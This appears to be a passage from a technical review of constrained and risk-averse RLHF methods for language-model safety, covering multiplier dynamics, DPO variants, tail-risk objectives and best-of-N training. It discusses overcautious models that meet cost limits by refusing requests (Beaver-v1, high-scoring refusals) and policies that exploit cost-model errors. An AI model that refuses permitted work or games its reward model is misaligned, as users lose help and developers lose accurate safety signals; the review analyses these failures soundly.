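Li, Ju and Shroff explain the cause with a game in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026). One player changes $x$ to raise the product $xy$, and the other changes $y$ to lower it. The solution is $x = y = 0$. If both players move at once with a step size of 0.1, each move takes them about 0.5% farther from the solution, so they spiral outward.

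In general, the standard method guarantees only that the average of all the policies produced during training approaches the solution. But a developer releases one policy, usually the last, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that averaging policy parameters is not possible in a large model.

Li, Ju and Shroff's remedy is to update both sides using a prediction of the next gradient. Their implementation updates the multiplier $\lambda$ using twice the current violation minus the previous one. If the mean cost is over the limit by 5, then 3, then 1, the standard method raises $\lambda$ all three times. The optimistic method treats the second violation as 1 and the third as −1, so it starts lowering $\lambda$ before the policy is back within the limit.

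They prove that the last policy converges to the solution and that its distance from the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor per iteration. The proof assumes that some policy meets the limit by a margin, that scores are bounded, and that the reference policy gives every response at least some minimum probability. The result applies when a policy can be any distribution over responses. For a neural network, the last policy gets only to within some distance of the solution, which depends on the errors in each update.

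They also tested the method on Alpaca-7B with the Safe RLHF reward and cost models. The optimistic version met the limit with competitive reward, while the standard version ended up less safe. But they had chosen large step sizes to make the standard method unstable. Their policy learning rate was about five times Dai and colleagues', and their multiplier step size was at least 12 times as large. The experiment is good evidence that the method works even with poor settings, but it does not show how much it would help a well-tuned run.

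*Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the adaptive multiplier with a penalty that has a fixed rate. The penalty applies to any excess of mean cost over the limit and is zero when the limit is met. In theory, the rate only has to exceed the correct multiplier, which is easier than matching it exactly. In the earlier example, any rate above 0.304 would work. According to the paper, the method enforces safety in expectation, not for each response.

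### Limits met by refusing and limits out of reach

A model can easily lower its mean cost by refusing requests. Signs that it is doing this are a mean cost far below the limit and a drop in reward. Beaver-v1, the model from the first round of Safe RLHF, had a limit of 0. Liu, Zheng and Sun measured its mean cost at −11.64 and its mean reward at only 0.39 in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). A model they trained themselves had a mean cost of −0.58 and a reward of 4.26. The two models started from different base models, so the training method may not explain the whole gap, but Beaver-v1 was clearly far more cautious than its limit required.

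The choice of test prompts can hide this problem. In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) note that the Safe RLHF evaluation used the same red-teaming prompts to measure both helpfulness and safety. In their early experiments, GPT-4 rated some safety-trained models as more helpful on such prompts than the researchers did. They switched to 129 harmless prompts for helpfulness and 83 red-teaming prompts for safety.

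A limit can also be impossible to meet. If even a refusal has a cost of −10, no policy can reach a mean of −12. The multiplier $\lambda$ then keeps rising, the cost levels off above the limit, and the reward collapses. In Safe RLHF, the reward has a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$, so when $\lambda = 99$ the reward counts for 1% of the objective.

Limits that are only just within reach cause a milder form of the same trouble. Wachi and colleagues use a bound on the correct multiplier,

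$$\lambda^* \le \frac{\text{objective of the best policy} - \text{objective of a safe policy}}{\text{the safe policy's margin below the limit}}$$

where the objective is mean reward minus the KL penalty. Suppose a policy that always refuses has a mean cost of −10 and an objective 4 points lower than the best policy's. With a limit of 0, its margin is 10 and the multiplier is at most 0.4. With a limit of −9 the bound is 4, and with −9.9 it is 40. A developer can therefore start by measuring the mean cost of a policy that refuses everything, then set the limit well above it.

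Requiring every response to have a cost of 0 or less leaves no margin in this sense, because the positive part of cost cannot average below zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* therefore replaces the multiplier with a penalty that only rises, up to a cap.

### Constrained versions of direct preference optimization

Two of these papers avoid reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes the formula for the best policy under a given reward and solves it for the reward. The log of the ratio between that policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's determines the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. A developer can therefore fit the policy directly to pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

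Constrained DPO (C-DPO), from Liu and colleagues, keeps the multiplier. For a given $\lambda$, a developer scores both responses in every pair with $r - \lambda c$, relabels which one is preferred, and runs DPO on the result. The developer then raises or lowers $\lambda$ depending on the new policy's mean cost. This finds the constrained optimum if the dataset is large enough and DPO fits the new preferences perfectly. C-DPO still needs a reward model and a cost model, and each new value of $\lambda$ requires another round of DPO.

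Wachi and colleagues' method, SACPO, trains for one goal after the other. It relies on the fact that the exponential in the formula splits in two:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \underbrace{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}_{\text{policy trained for reward}} \cdot\ e^{-\lambda^* c(x,y)/\beta}$$

A developer can train for helpfulness first, then use the resulting model as the reference policy for safety training with a KL coefficient of $\beta/\lambda^*$. The two steps can use different datasets and algorithms. Their order doesn't matter in theory, and it usually made little difference in the experiments.

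SACPO does not adjust $\lambda$ during training, because evaluations of a language model are noisy and repeated training takes a lot of compute. In one variant, the developer trains a helpful model and an overcautious one, then averages their weights in different proportions until the balance is right. Averaging worked here, despite the objection to it in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, perhaps because both models came from the same starting point. GPT-4 judged the best SACPO models more helpful and more harmless than Safe RLHF's.

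Wachi and colleagues also prove bounds on how much reward SACPO can lose and how far it can exceed the cost limit. These bounds grow exponentially with the combined error in the estimated reward, safety score and multiplier, through a factor of $e^{2 \times \text{error}/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.1 gives a factor of 7.4 and an error of 0.5 gives about 22,000, so the guarantee is useful only if the estimates are very accurate. Without an adaptive multiplier, the method can also fail to meet the cost limit. Rectified Policy Optimization reports a mean cost of +4.12 for SACPO on Llama3.2-3B.

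### Testing whether the limit really holds

A policy can meet the limit on its training samples and still exceed it on new ones. To address this, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) propose HC-RLHF in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. The method first trains against a stricter constraint, requiring the mean cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay within the limit. It then runs a statistical test on prompts held back from training. If the upper confidence bound on the mean cost is over the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

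If the test uses 4,000 responses whose harm scores have a standard deviation of 10, and the developer accepts a 10% risk of error, the upper bound is about 0.2 above the measured mean. With a limit of 0, a policy with a measured mean of −0.3 passes and one with −0.1 fails.

The method is guaranteed to have at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose mean cost exceeds the limit. This guarantee assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, that users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test, and that the cost model's scores are accurate.

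In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. Thirty trials without a failure are just enough to rule out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence. In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF once at each of five limits. Both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. The extra safety did not seem to reduce helpfulness. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's response more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 cases and less helpful in 30.

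The standard deviation in the training constraint also somewhat discourages the worst responses, because it penalizes each response according to the square of its distance from the mean cost. But it penalizes unusually safe responses in the same way, and it weakens as the sample size grows.

### How very safe responses offset harmful ones

All of these methods limit the average cost, so a very low cost on one response can offset a high cost on another. The experiments in Rectified Policy Optimization show how much harm this can leave. The last column gives the share of responses with a cost of 0 or less.

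| Starting model | Training | Mean cost | Responses scored as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% |
| | Rectified Policy Optimization | −13.85 | 96.08% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.59% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% |
| | Rectified Policy Optimization | −12.43 | 91.46% |

On Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF lowered the mean cost to almost 7 points below zero, yet nearly a quarter of the responses had a positive cost. Another test started with a model whose mean cost was below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training against the mean limit made the model no safer, because the limit was already met. Training against the positive part of the cost reduced the number of unsafe responses.

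The mix of prompts also affects how much harm the limit allows. If half the prompts are harmless and their responses have an average cost of −10, the responses to the other half can average +10 without breaking a limit of 0. A developer who adds harmless prompts to discourage refusals therefore also loosens the constraint on the dangerous ones. Separate limits for different kinds of prompts would help, but costs could still offset each other within each kind.

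A defender of average limits could reply that a strict enough limit also shrinks the tail. This is true if costs are never negative. Each response with a cost of at least $a$ then adds at least $a$ to the total and nothing can cancel it, which gives Markov's inequality and a similar bound on CVaR:

$$P(C \ge a) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{a}, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\alpha}$$

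With a mean cost of 0.01, at most one response in 1,000 can have a cost of 10 or more, and the worst 1% can average at most 1. But to ensure that fewer than one response in a million has a cost of 10 or more, the mean would have to be below 0.00001. To confirm that, a developer would have to sample enough responses to see the rare failures themselves, so the average would be no easier to measure than the tail.

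Learned cost scores can be negative, and then Markov's inequality does not apply. If 90% of responses have a cost of −10 and 10% have a cost of +80, the mean is −1. A weaker version holds if no response can score below some floor $-m$, because adding $m$ to every cost makes them all nonnegative:

$$P(C \ge a) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C] + m}{a + m}$$

If the lowest possible cost is −20, a mean cost of 0 still allows up to two-thirds of responses to have a cost of 10 or more, while a mean of −19 allows only 3.3%. A limit on the average therefore controls the tail only when it is close to the minimum, and almost every response must then be about as safe as the safest possible one. For many prompts that would be a refusal, so the policy would lose most of its helpfulness. A developer can avoid this loss by limiting the tail directly, with CVaR or a method such as RAD, which *Safe Inference-Time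 Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes as a constraint on the distribution of costs.

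## Training against the most harmful outputs

An ordinary RLHF update averages over a batch of responses, most of which are harmless. Training against the tail, meaning the worst responses, requires giving them more weight. The simplest method, RA-RLHF, sorts the batch and updates the policy only on the lowest-scoring responses. Risk-conditioned RLHF learns the score at which the tail begins for each prompt. Both methods maximize the average reward in the tail instead of the average over all responses. RAD still maximizes mean reward but constrains the distribution of costs.

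### Updating on the lowest-scoring responses

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) describes risk-averse RLHF (RA-RLHF). In each round, the policy responds to $B$ randomly drawn prompts and a reward model scores the responses. The algorithm then runs an ordinary proximal policy optimization update on only the $B_0$ lowest-scoring responses.

The number of responses it keeps changes during training. For the first $i_0$ rounds, the algorithm uses the full batch. The number then falls at a constant rate until round $i_1$, when only the tail share $\alpha$ is left:

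$$B_0 = \left\lceil B \cdot \max\left(\alpha,\ 1 - (1-\alpha)\,\frac{i - i_0}{i_1 - i_0}\right)\right\rceil$$

If $i_0$ is 30, $i_1$ is 95 and $\alpha$ is 20%, round 62 uses about 61% of the batch.

The full batches at the start give the policy some successes to learn from. In theory, the gradient of CVaR weights each response in the tail by how far its score $R_i$ falls below the tail's threshold $\hat q$:

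$$\nabla J_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\alpha B} \sum_{R_i \le \hat q} (R_i - \hat q)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_i|x_i)$$

Every factor $R_i - \hat q$ is zero or negative, so this update directly lowers the probability of bad responses but uses no examples of good ones. Bai and colleagues had the same problem with red-teaming data that never included a good reply to a harmful request. Chaudhary and colleagues also start from a model fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text, so that it already produces some acceptable responses to difficult prompts.

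RA-RLHF ranks responses to different prompts against each other, so the tail it controls is pooled across prompts. If a fifth of the prompts are hostile and responses to them always score lowest, then with a tail share of 20%, the last rounds are ordinary RLHF on those prompts, and an occasional bad response to a friendly prompt has no effect on training.

The evaluation also focuses on hard prompts. In one task, the model completes a film review and a classifier scores how positive the text is. Chaudhary and colleagues averaged the scores of completions for the test prompts with the most negative openings, those scoring −2.5 or lower. They did much the same for toxicity with two sets of online text, Jigsaw and RealToxicityPrompts. Higher scores are better in both tasks, and the averages are over completions of hard prompts, not over the worst outputs.

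| Task | Model | Before training | RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GPT-2 (117 million parameters) | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Film reviews | GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | −2.67 | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Jigsaw | GPT-2 | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | GPT-2 | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The GPT-2 results come from three training runs per method. The difference between the two methods on film reviews is about twice its standard error, so some of it could be chance. The toxicity differences are at least five times their standard errors. The GPT-J result comes from a single run that covered only 70% of the training data because of a 24-hour limit on computing time.

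The gains came with slightly worse language quality. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a fixed set of real texts, was 47.4 for RA-RLHF and 44.3 for RLHF on positive film reviews. With GPT-J, it was 23.0 against 22.1. Shrinking the tail share from 40% to 20% raised GPT-2's average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and its perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. RA-RLHF may have moved further from its starting model than RLHF did, which may explain some of its advantage. A run of ordinary RLHF with a weaker KL penalty would have helped test this.

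The scores are also a poor measure of helpfulness. In one test prompt, a reviewer calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and the text breaks off just as the reviewer turns to the acting. The RA-RLHF model completed the review by calling the acting fantastic and saying the reviewer would watch the film over and over. The classifier gave this cheerful continuation +0.69, even though it contradicts the rest of the review, and gave the RLHF model's continuation −1.50.

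RA-RLHF is attractive mainly because it is simple. It needs one reward model, and sorting the scores takes almost no computation. But it wastes most of the responses the policy generates. With a tail share of 20%, the last rounds of training leave 80% of responses unused, and with a tail share of 1%, they would use only one response from a batch of 100.

### Learning where each prompt's tail begins

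Risk-conditioned RLHF, the method in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, samples 32 responses to each of eight prompts per round. It identifies a tail within each prompt's responses, so a rare bad response to a friendly prompt counts. It trains one policy for a range of tail shares, and the developer picks one when using the model.

Write $G$ for a response's reward minus its share of the KL penalty. A small network predicts the threshold $\eta(x, \alpha)$ from the prompt and the tail share, and training adjusts the network and the policy together to maximize CVaR. Their gradients are

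$$\nabla_\omega J = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\mathbf{1}\{G \le \eta\}\right) \nabla_\omega\, \eta\right]$$

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\eta - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}(\eta - G)_+ - \tfrac{\beta}{\alpha}\mathbf{1}\{G \le \eta\}\right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\right]$$

where $\omega$ stands for the threshold network's weights, $\theta$ for the policy's, and $\mathbf{1}\{G \le \eta\}$ is 1 for a response in the tail and 0 otherwise.

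The first gradient moves the threshold toward the quantile where the tail begins. When $\alpha$ is 20%, each response below the threshold lowers it four times as much as each response above raises it.

We can subtract $\eta$ from every weight in the policy's gradient without changing the expected update. Responses above the threshold then have a weight of 0, a response one point below it has −5, and a response two points below has −10. The experiments used a $\beta$ of 0.05, so the term with $\beta$ subtracts another 0.25 from the weight of every response in the tail.

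This weighting gives every answer above the threshold the same weight, so it doesn't distinguish a good answer from an excellent one. That suits a harmlessness score. If a developer applied it to a score that also included helpfulness, training would not directly push the policy to improve its best answers.

The policy also has to know which tail share the developer wants. The method keeps the model's original weights frozen and adds five small trainable updates to selected weight matrices in its attention layers. Another small network turns $\alpha$ into five mixing proportions $m_k(\alpha)$ that add up to one:

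$$W_\alpha = W + 2\sum_{k=1}^{5} m_k(\alpha)\, B_k A_k$$

Each product $B_k A_k$ has rank 8, so it needs far fewer numbers than a full matrix. For the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70M, the updates added 1% to the parameter count and 8% to the training time. Using one update instead of five lowered the safety scores by 7.6% on average, while using 16 raised them by only 0.4%. Stating the tail share in the prompt gave weaker control.

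Training covered tail shares $\alpha$ of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and the tests used shares in between. The paper proves that the error at an untrained share is at most $\varepsilon + 2Lh$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error at the trained shares, $h$ is the widest gap between neighboring trained shares, and $L$ limits how fast the result can change with $\alpha$. Since $L$ contains the factor $1/\alpha_{\min}$, the bound gets looser as the range extends to smaller tails.

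The safety test used questions and a cost model from the Safe RLHF project. The score is the negative of the cost, so higher is safer. The model wrote 64 responses to each question. The table shows the results for Pythia-70M. The two policies with a fixed tail share used RA-RLHF.

| Policy | Average of the worst 20% | Average of the worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Fixed tail share of 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
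| Fixed tail share of 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Risk-conditioned | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Training on nearly the whole distribution left the worst fifth of responses about three points less safe than training on the worst tenth did. But the policy trained on the worst tenth also scored well on the worst 80%, so a developer who cared only about this score would have little reason to adjust the tail share. The reason to adjust it is that too much caution makes answers less helpful. This test does not measure helpfulness, and a policy could score well by refusing.

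The control seems to change behavior. When the developer asked for a tail share of 16%, the worst fifth of responses averaged 8.55. At 46%, they averaged 6.12. In one Pythia-2.8B example, a user asks for help poisoning someone. With a share of 20%, the model refuses and suggests talking to the person or getting legal advice. With the less cautious share of 80%, it still starts by refusing, but then says that any attempt to make a lethal poison should have professional supervision, which makes the answer worse without making it more useful.

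*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* reports similar success with two larger models. The risk-conditioned policy's worst fifth averaged 8.61 for Pythia-2.8B and 8.68 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These numbers are doubtful because the safety scores differ between models by nearly constant amounts, which separate training runs on such different models would not produce. The safety test has 28 scores for the untrained model, the prompted model and the five policies with fixed tail shares. All 28 are exactly 0.05 higher for Pythia-2.8B than for Pythia-70M, and 0.11 to 0.13 higher for Llama than for Pythia-70M.

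Some of the Pythia-70M scores are also inconsistent with each other. Under the policy with a fixed share of 50%, the worst 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of responses average 5.75, 7.49, 8.87 and 9.10. If these averages came from the same responses, those between the 40% and 60% marks would average 11.6 and those between 60% and 80% would average 9.8. The second average can't be lower than the first, because the responses are ranked from lowest score to highest. The averages could have come from separate samples, but random error would then be larger than many of the differences between methods. The experiments are weak evidence that the method works, and the larger models add no independent support, so the argument for a learned threshold rests mostly on the mathematics.

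### Constraining the whole distribution of costs

Chittepu and colleagues designed RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance) to fit into Safe RLHF. The policy still maximizes mean reward minus the KL penalty, and a multiplier still enforces a safety constraint, but the constraint compares the policy's whole distribution of costs with the reference policy's.

Suppose we sort 1,000 costs from each policy. If the new policy's cost is no higher than the reference policy's at any rank, then every sensible measure of risk will favor the new policy. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. It is a demanding standard, because two policies can easily each be better at some ranks. RAD therefore adds up the improvements and requires the total to reach a target $\kappa$:

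$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(u) - Q_\pi(u)\big)_+\,du \;\ge\; \kappa$$

$Q_{\text{ref}}$ and $Q_\pi$ are the quantile functions of cost under the two policies, and $w$ is a weight function. Chittepu and colleagues tried equal weights, a single quantile, CVaR with a tail share of 10%, and several smoothly increasing weights. One of these smooth weights, $3u^2$, corresponds to worst-of-N with three responses. InfAlign also uses the worst-of-N measure.

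In each round, the policy generates two responses per prompt, and RAD estimates the quantiles from the pooled costs. Each response gets a bonus for every quantile that its cost does not exceed. With CVaR weights, only quantiles in the highest-cost tenth add to the bonus, so the safest 90% of responses get the full amount and the most harmful response gets almost none. RAD scales the bonus by the multiplier $\lambda$ and adds it to the ordinary reward.

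Chittepu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. They set $\kappa$ to 10 and gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10 on mean cost. The two targets were comparable because the reference policy's mean cost was about zero. They trained each version three times. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini judged RAD's response less or more harmful than Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. The remaining comparisons were ties.

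| Method | Safe responses | Helpfulness compared with Safe RLHF | Less harmful / more harmful on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 55% | Lower | |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | | |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | Similar | 38.0% / 39.8% |
| RAD, single quantile | 88% | Lower | 39.6% / 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | Lower | 28.6% / 24.9% |
| RAD, linear weights ($2u$) | 94% | Lower | 34.2% / 28.9% |
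| RAD, power weights ($3u^2$) | 96% | Similar | 30.4% / 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | Similar | 28.0% / 19.9% |
| RAD, Wang weights (from insurance pricing) | 96% | Similar | 24.7% / 25.5% |

RAD with equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF, so the improvement seems to come from weighting the tail more heavily, not from comparing distributions alone. The version with CVaR weights had a lower CVaR than Safe RLHF but a higher mean cost, which is consistent with its constraint, since that constraint emphasizes the tail over the average.

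The method's advantage is less certain outside the training setup. The cost model that judged responses safe or unsafe was also used in training, so a policy that had learned to exploit the cost model's errors would look safe too. On HarmBench, where the judge was independent, the CVaR version's lead over Safe RLHF was smaller than the variation between training runs. The versions with power and exponential weights had clearer leads. HarmBench comparisons also count every prompt equally, so they don't show whether the worst responses became milder.

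CVaR's lower helpfulness may be partly due to a tail share that was too large. When 97% of responses are safe, the worst 10% consists of the 3% that are unsafe and another 7% that are already safe. Much of the training then goes into making acceptable responses even more cautious. A smaller tail share would avoid this but leave fewer tail examples in each batch.

Power and exponential weights put about 27% of their weight on the worst tenth of responses and spread the rest over the others. Training with them produced almost the same share of safe responses as CVaR, without CVaR's loss of helpfulness. This supports mixing the tail with the rest of the distribution, although linear weights, which put 19% on the worst tenth, did reduce helpfulness.

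### How RAD's constraint can accept a worse tail

RAD's constraint counts only the ranks at which the new policy is better. It ignores the ranks at which the new policy is worse, even if those are the most harmful responses. Here is an example with 100 responses from each policy, sorted by cost:

| Responses | Reference policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| 90 with the lowest costs | −10 | −10 |
| Next 5 | 10 | −10 |
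| 5 with the highest costs | 20 | 60 |

Suppose RAD uses CVaR weights with a tail share of 10%. In half of the tail, the cost falls by 20 points, which contributes an improvement of 10. In the other half, the cost rises, which contributes zero. The total improvement is therefore 10, and the new policy meets a target of 10. But the average cost of its worst tenth of responses has risen from 15 to 25, and the cost of its very worst responses has tripled.

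Chittepu and colleagues derive the relation that explains this. Write $\rho_w$ for the risk measure with weights $w$:

$$\rho_w(C_{\text{ref}}) - \rho_w(C_\pi) = \underbrace{\int_0^1 w\,(Q_{\text{ref}} - Q_\pi)_+\,du}_{\text{improvements}} \;-\; \underbrace{\int_0^1 w\,(Q_\pi - Q_{\text{ref}})_+\,du}_{\text{reverse gaps}}$$

The constraint sets a lower bound on only the first term. In the example, the improvements are 10 and the reverse gaps are 20, so risk rises by 10. RAD guarantees that risk falls by at least $\kappa$ only if the reverse gaps are zero.

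They acknowledge this condition but answer that the reverse gaps shrink during training and typically approach zero near the end. The results partly support this. For every weighting, the trained policy had a lower value of the corresponding risk measure than the reference policy, so improvements outweighed any reverse gaps. But the reference policy gave unsafe responses 45% of the time, which left a lot of room for improvement at most ranks. A developer who starts with a model that rarely fails has less room, and a few new severe failures could matter more.

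The constraint itself does not make the reverse gaps shrink. Once a quantile is worse than the reference policy's, a small change to it doesn't affect the total improvement, so the bonus for that quantile disappears. In the example, responses with costs of 60 and 30 would get the same bonus, because both costs are higher than any the reference policy produces. RAD smooths its objective slightly to make it differentiable, which could weaken this effect but is unlikely to remove it.

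A developer could close the loophole by constraining the difference between the two terms, which is the same as requiring the policy's CVaR to be at least $\kappa$ below the reference policy's. The developer could also keep RAD as it is and measure the reverse gaps on new responses after training. Either way, the target is relative to the reference policy. If the worst tenth of the reference policy's responses has an average cost of 25, a reduction of 10 still leaves the trained policy's worst tenth at 15, so a developer who wants the worst responses to be mild also needs an absolute limit.

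### Measuring risk at every token

All these methods score a response only after it is complete. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a training method can also measure risk at each step. A nested risk measure does this by working backward. At each token, it applies a measure such as CVaR to the values of the possible continuations, then uses the result in the calculation for the previous token.

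Suppose a response can go wrong at two points, each with a probability of 10%, and has a harm score of 10 if it goes wrong at both and 0 otherwise. One response in 100 is then harmful, and the worst 10% of complete responses have an average harm score of 1. Applying CVaR with a 10% share at each point gives a different result. If the response has already gone wrong at the first point, the worst 10% of continuations have a harm score of 10. The worst 10% of outcomes at the first point are the ones where the response goes wrong, so the nested measure is 10.

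Using a share of $\alpha$ at each of $T$ tokens can narrow the focus to as little as the worst $\alpha^T$ of complete responses. With a share of 99% and 100 tokens, that is the worst 37%. The actual share depends on where the risk lies, so a given $\alpha$ does not correspond to a fixed share of responses.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, used this idea in Ra-DPO, a variant of direct preference optimization. It adds a term to the usual loss that depends on the sum

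$$D(x, y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Phi_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left(\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \,|\, x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(z \,|\, x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

where $z$ is a possible next token, $y_{<t}$ is the response so far and $\Phi$ is the risk measure. If $\Phi$ were the mean, this would be the KL divergence added up token by token. The loss discourages the policy from moving further from the reference policy on rejected responses than on preferred ones.

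In Ra-DPO, risk means drift from the reference policy, not harm. If the policy stops producing a token that would begin a dangerous instruction, the formula treats this like the loss of any other token. In tests with Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B, Ra-DPO generally reduced drift and predicted human preferences as well as or better than similar methods. On AlpacaEval, which tests general instruction-following, one version had a length-corrected win rate of 55.7%, compared with 44.7% for ordinary DPO. These results are useful, but the tests didn't measure the most harmful outputs. Ra-DPO also learns from a fixed set of response pairs, so it never samples the rare failures of the policy it is training.

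Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) do include harm in a later method, RSA, presented in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*. RSA applies nested risk measures to both reward and cost, and sets a limit on cost. Like SACPO, it trains for helpfulness and then for safety. In the helpfulness step, the ideal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each token by $e^{Q/\beta}$, where $Q$ is the risk-adjusted value of continuing from that token. They prove that repeated updates never lower the objective and always stay within the cost limit, provided each update solves its constrained problem. They also report that RSA stays helpful while suppressing rare, severe responses.

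A token-level measure can penalize a response at the point where it turns dangerous, instead of spreading the penalty over the whole text. But harm often depends on the complete answer, since a set of instructions can be dangerous even if no single sentence is. The method then has to estimate each token's risk from a score for the finished response, and an error in that estimate affects every earlier token. A developer who wants to limit the average harm of the worst 1% of responses still has to sample complete responses and score them.

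## Training for the best of several answers

To improve the best of several answers, a developer gives extra weight to the responses with the highest rewards, instead of the worst responses as when reducing harm. The right weight follows from the best-of-N objective, which is the expected highest reward among N responses to a prompt. This weight is hard to estimate because a training run can sample only a few responses for each prompt.

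### How training on the mean narrows a model's answers

Training on mean reward can make a model's best answers worse. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. On contest problems, the share of single attempts that passed every test rose from 21.1% to 25.7%. But the share of problems the model solved at least once in 128 attempts fell from 54.1% to 51.6%, and its answers became more confident and less varied.

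One cause is that a risky approach can have a low average reward even if its successes are excellent. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to rewrite slow C++ programs. The reward was the speedup, or zero if the new program gave a wrong output. Before training, 74.4% of the rewrites were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. Copying the original program reliably gives a reward of 1, and the models trained with GRPO and RLOO, a similar algorithm, ended up doing that. More than 98% of their programs were correct, but even the best of 1,024 attempts was on average no faster than the original.

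The team's method, TailRL, gives more weight to rare high rewards. It produced more incorrect programs, but its mean reward reached 2.92 and the best of 1,024 attempts was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original. Ordinary training therefore did badly even on mean reward, its own measure, because the model stopped attempting fast rewrites before it had learned to write them.

Small samples make this worse. A response with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of groups of 16. When training raises the probability of the more common responses, the rare one becomes even less likely to appear in the next group.

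Training also favors easy prompts over hard ones, according to *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026). Raising the success rate on an easy problem from 90% to 100% adds as much to the mean success rate as raising it on a hard problem from 0% to 10%, but it is usually much easier because the model only has to repeat what it already does well.

### The gradient for best-of-N

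Take one prompt, and let $F(t)$ be the probability that a response's reward is at most $t$. All N responses score at most $t$ with probability $F(t)^N$. If no reward can fall below some floor $a$, the expected best reward is

$$V_N = a + \int_a^\infty \big(1 - F(t)^N\big)\,dt$$

Changing the policy's weights changes $V_N$ only through $F$. The chance of scoring above $t$ has the gradient

$$\nabla\big(1 - F(t)\big) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{R > t\}\,\nabla \log \pi(y|x)\big]$$

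where $R$ is the reward of the response $y$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla V_N = \mathbb{E}\big[A_N(R)\,\nabla \log \pi(y|x)\big], \qquad A_N(R) = N\int_a^{R} F(t)^{N-1}\,dt$$

When N = 1, the weight $A_N(R)$ equals the reward, apart from a constant. When N is larger, the weight increases with reward at a rate proportional to $N F(t)^{N-1}$ at reward $t$. Best-of-N sampling multiplies the probability of a response with reward $t$ by this same factor.

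Suppose training samples four responses with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, and estimates $F$ from them. For N = 4, the interval from 0 to 1 adds $4 \times 0.25^3 = 0.06$ to the weight, and the interval from 2 to 3 adds $4 \times 0.75^3 = 1.69$. The table shows the weights after subtracting their average, which makes the updates less noisy. A positive weight makes a response more likely.

| Reward | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 |
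|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.50 | −1.25 | −0.72 |
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.75 | −0.66 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.16 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.53 |

Ordinary training encourages the response with a reward of 2, but training for the best of four discourages it. Training for the best of four also gives the two lowest-reward responses almost the same weight, so it hardly distinguishes a poor answer from a terrible one.

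Matrenok and colleagues worked out where this training leads if it also includes a KL penalty. The best policy has the same form as in ordinary RLHF, with the transformed reward $A_N$ in place of $R$:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{A_N(R)/\beta}$$

Here $F$ describes the rewards of the trained policy, so the solution appears on both sides of the equation. If a response can only succeed or fail, this reduces to one equation for the success rate $p$ after training:

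$$N(1-p)^{N-1} = \beta \log \frac{p\,(1-p_{\text{ref}})}{p_{\text{ref}}\,(1-p)}$$

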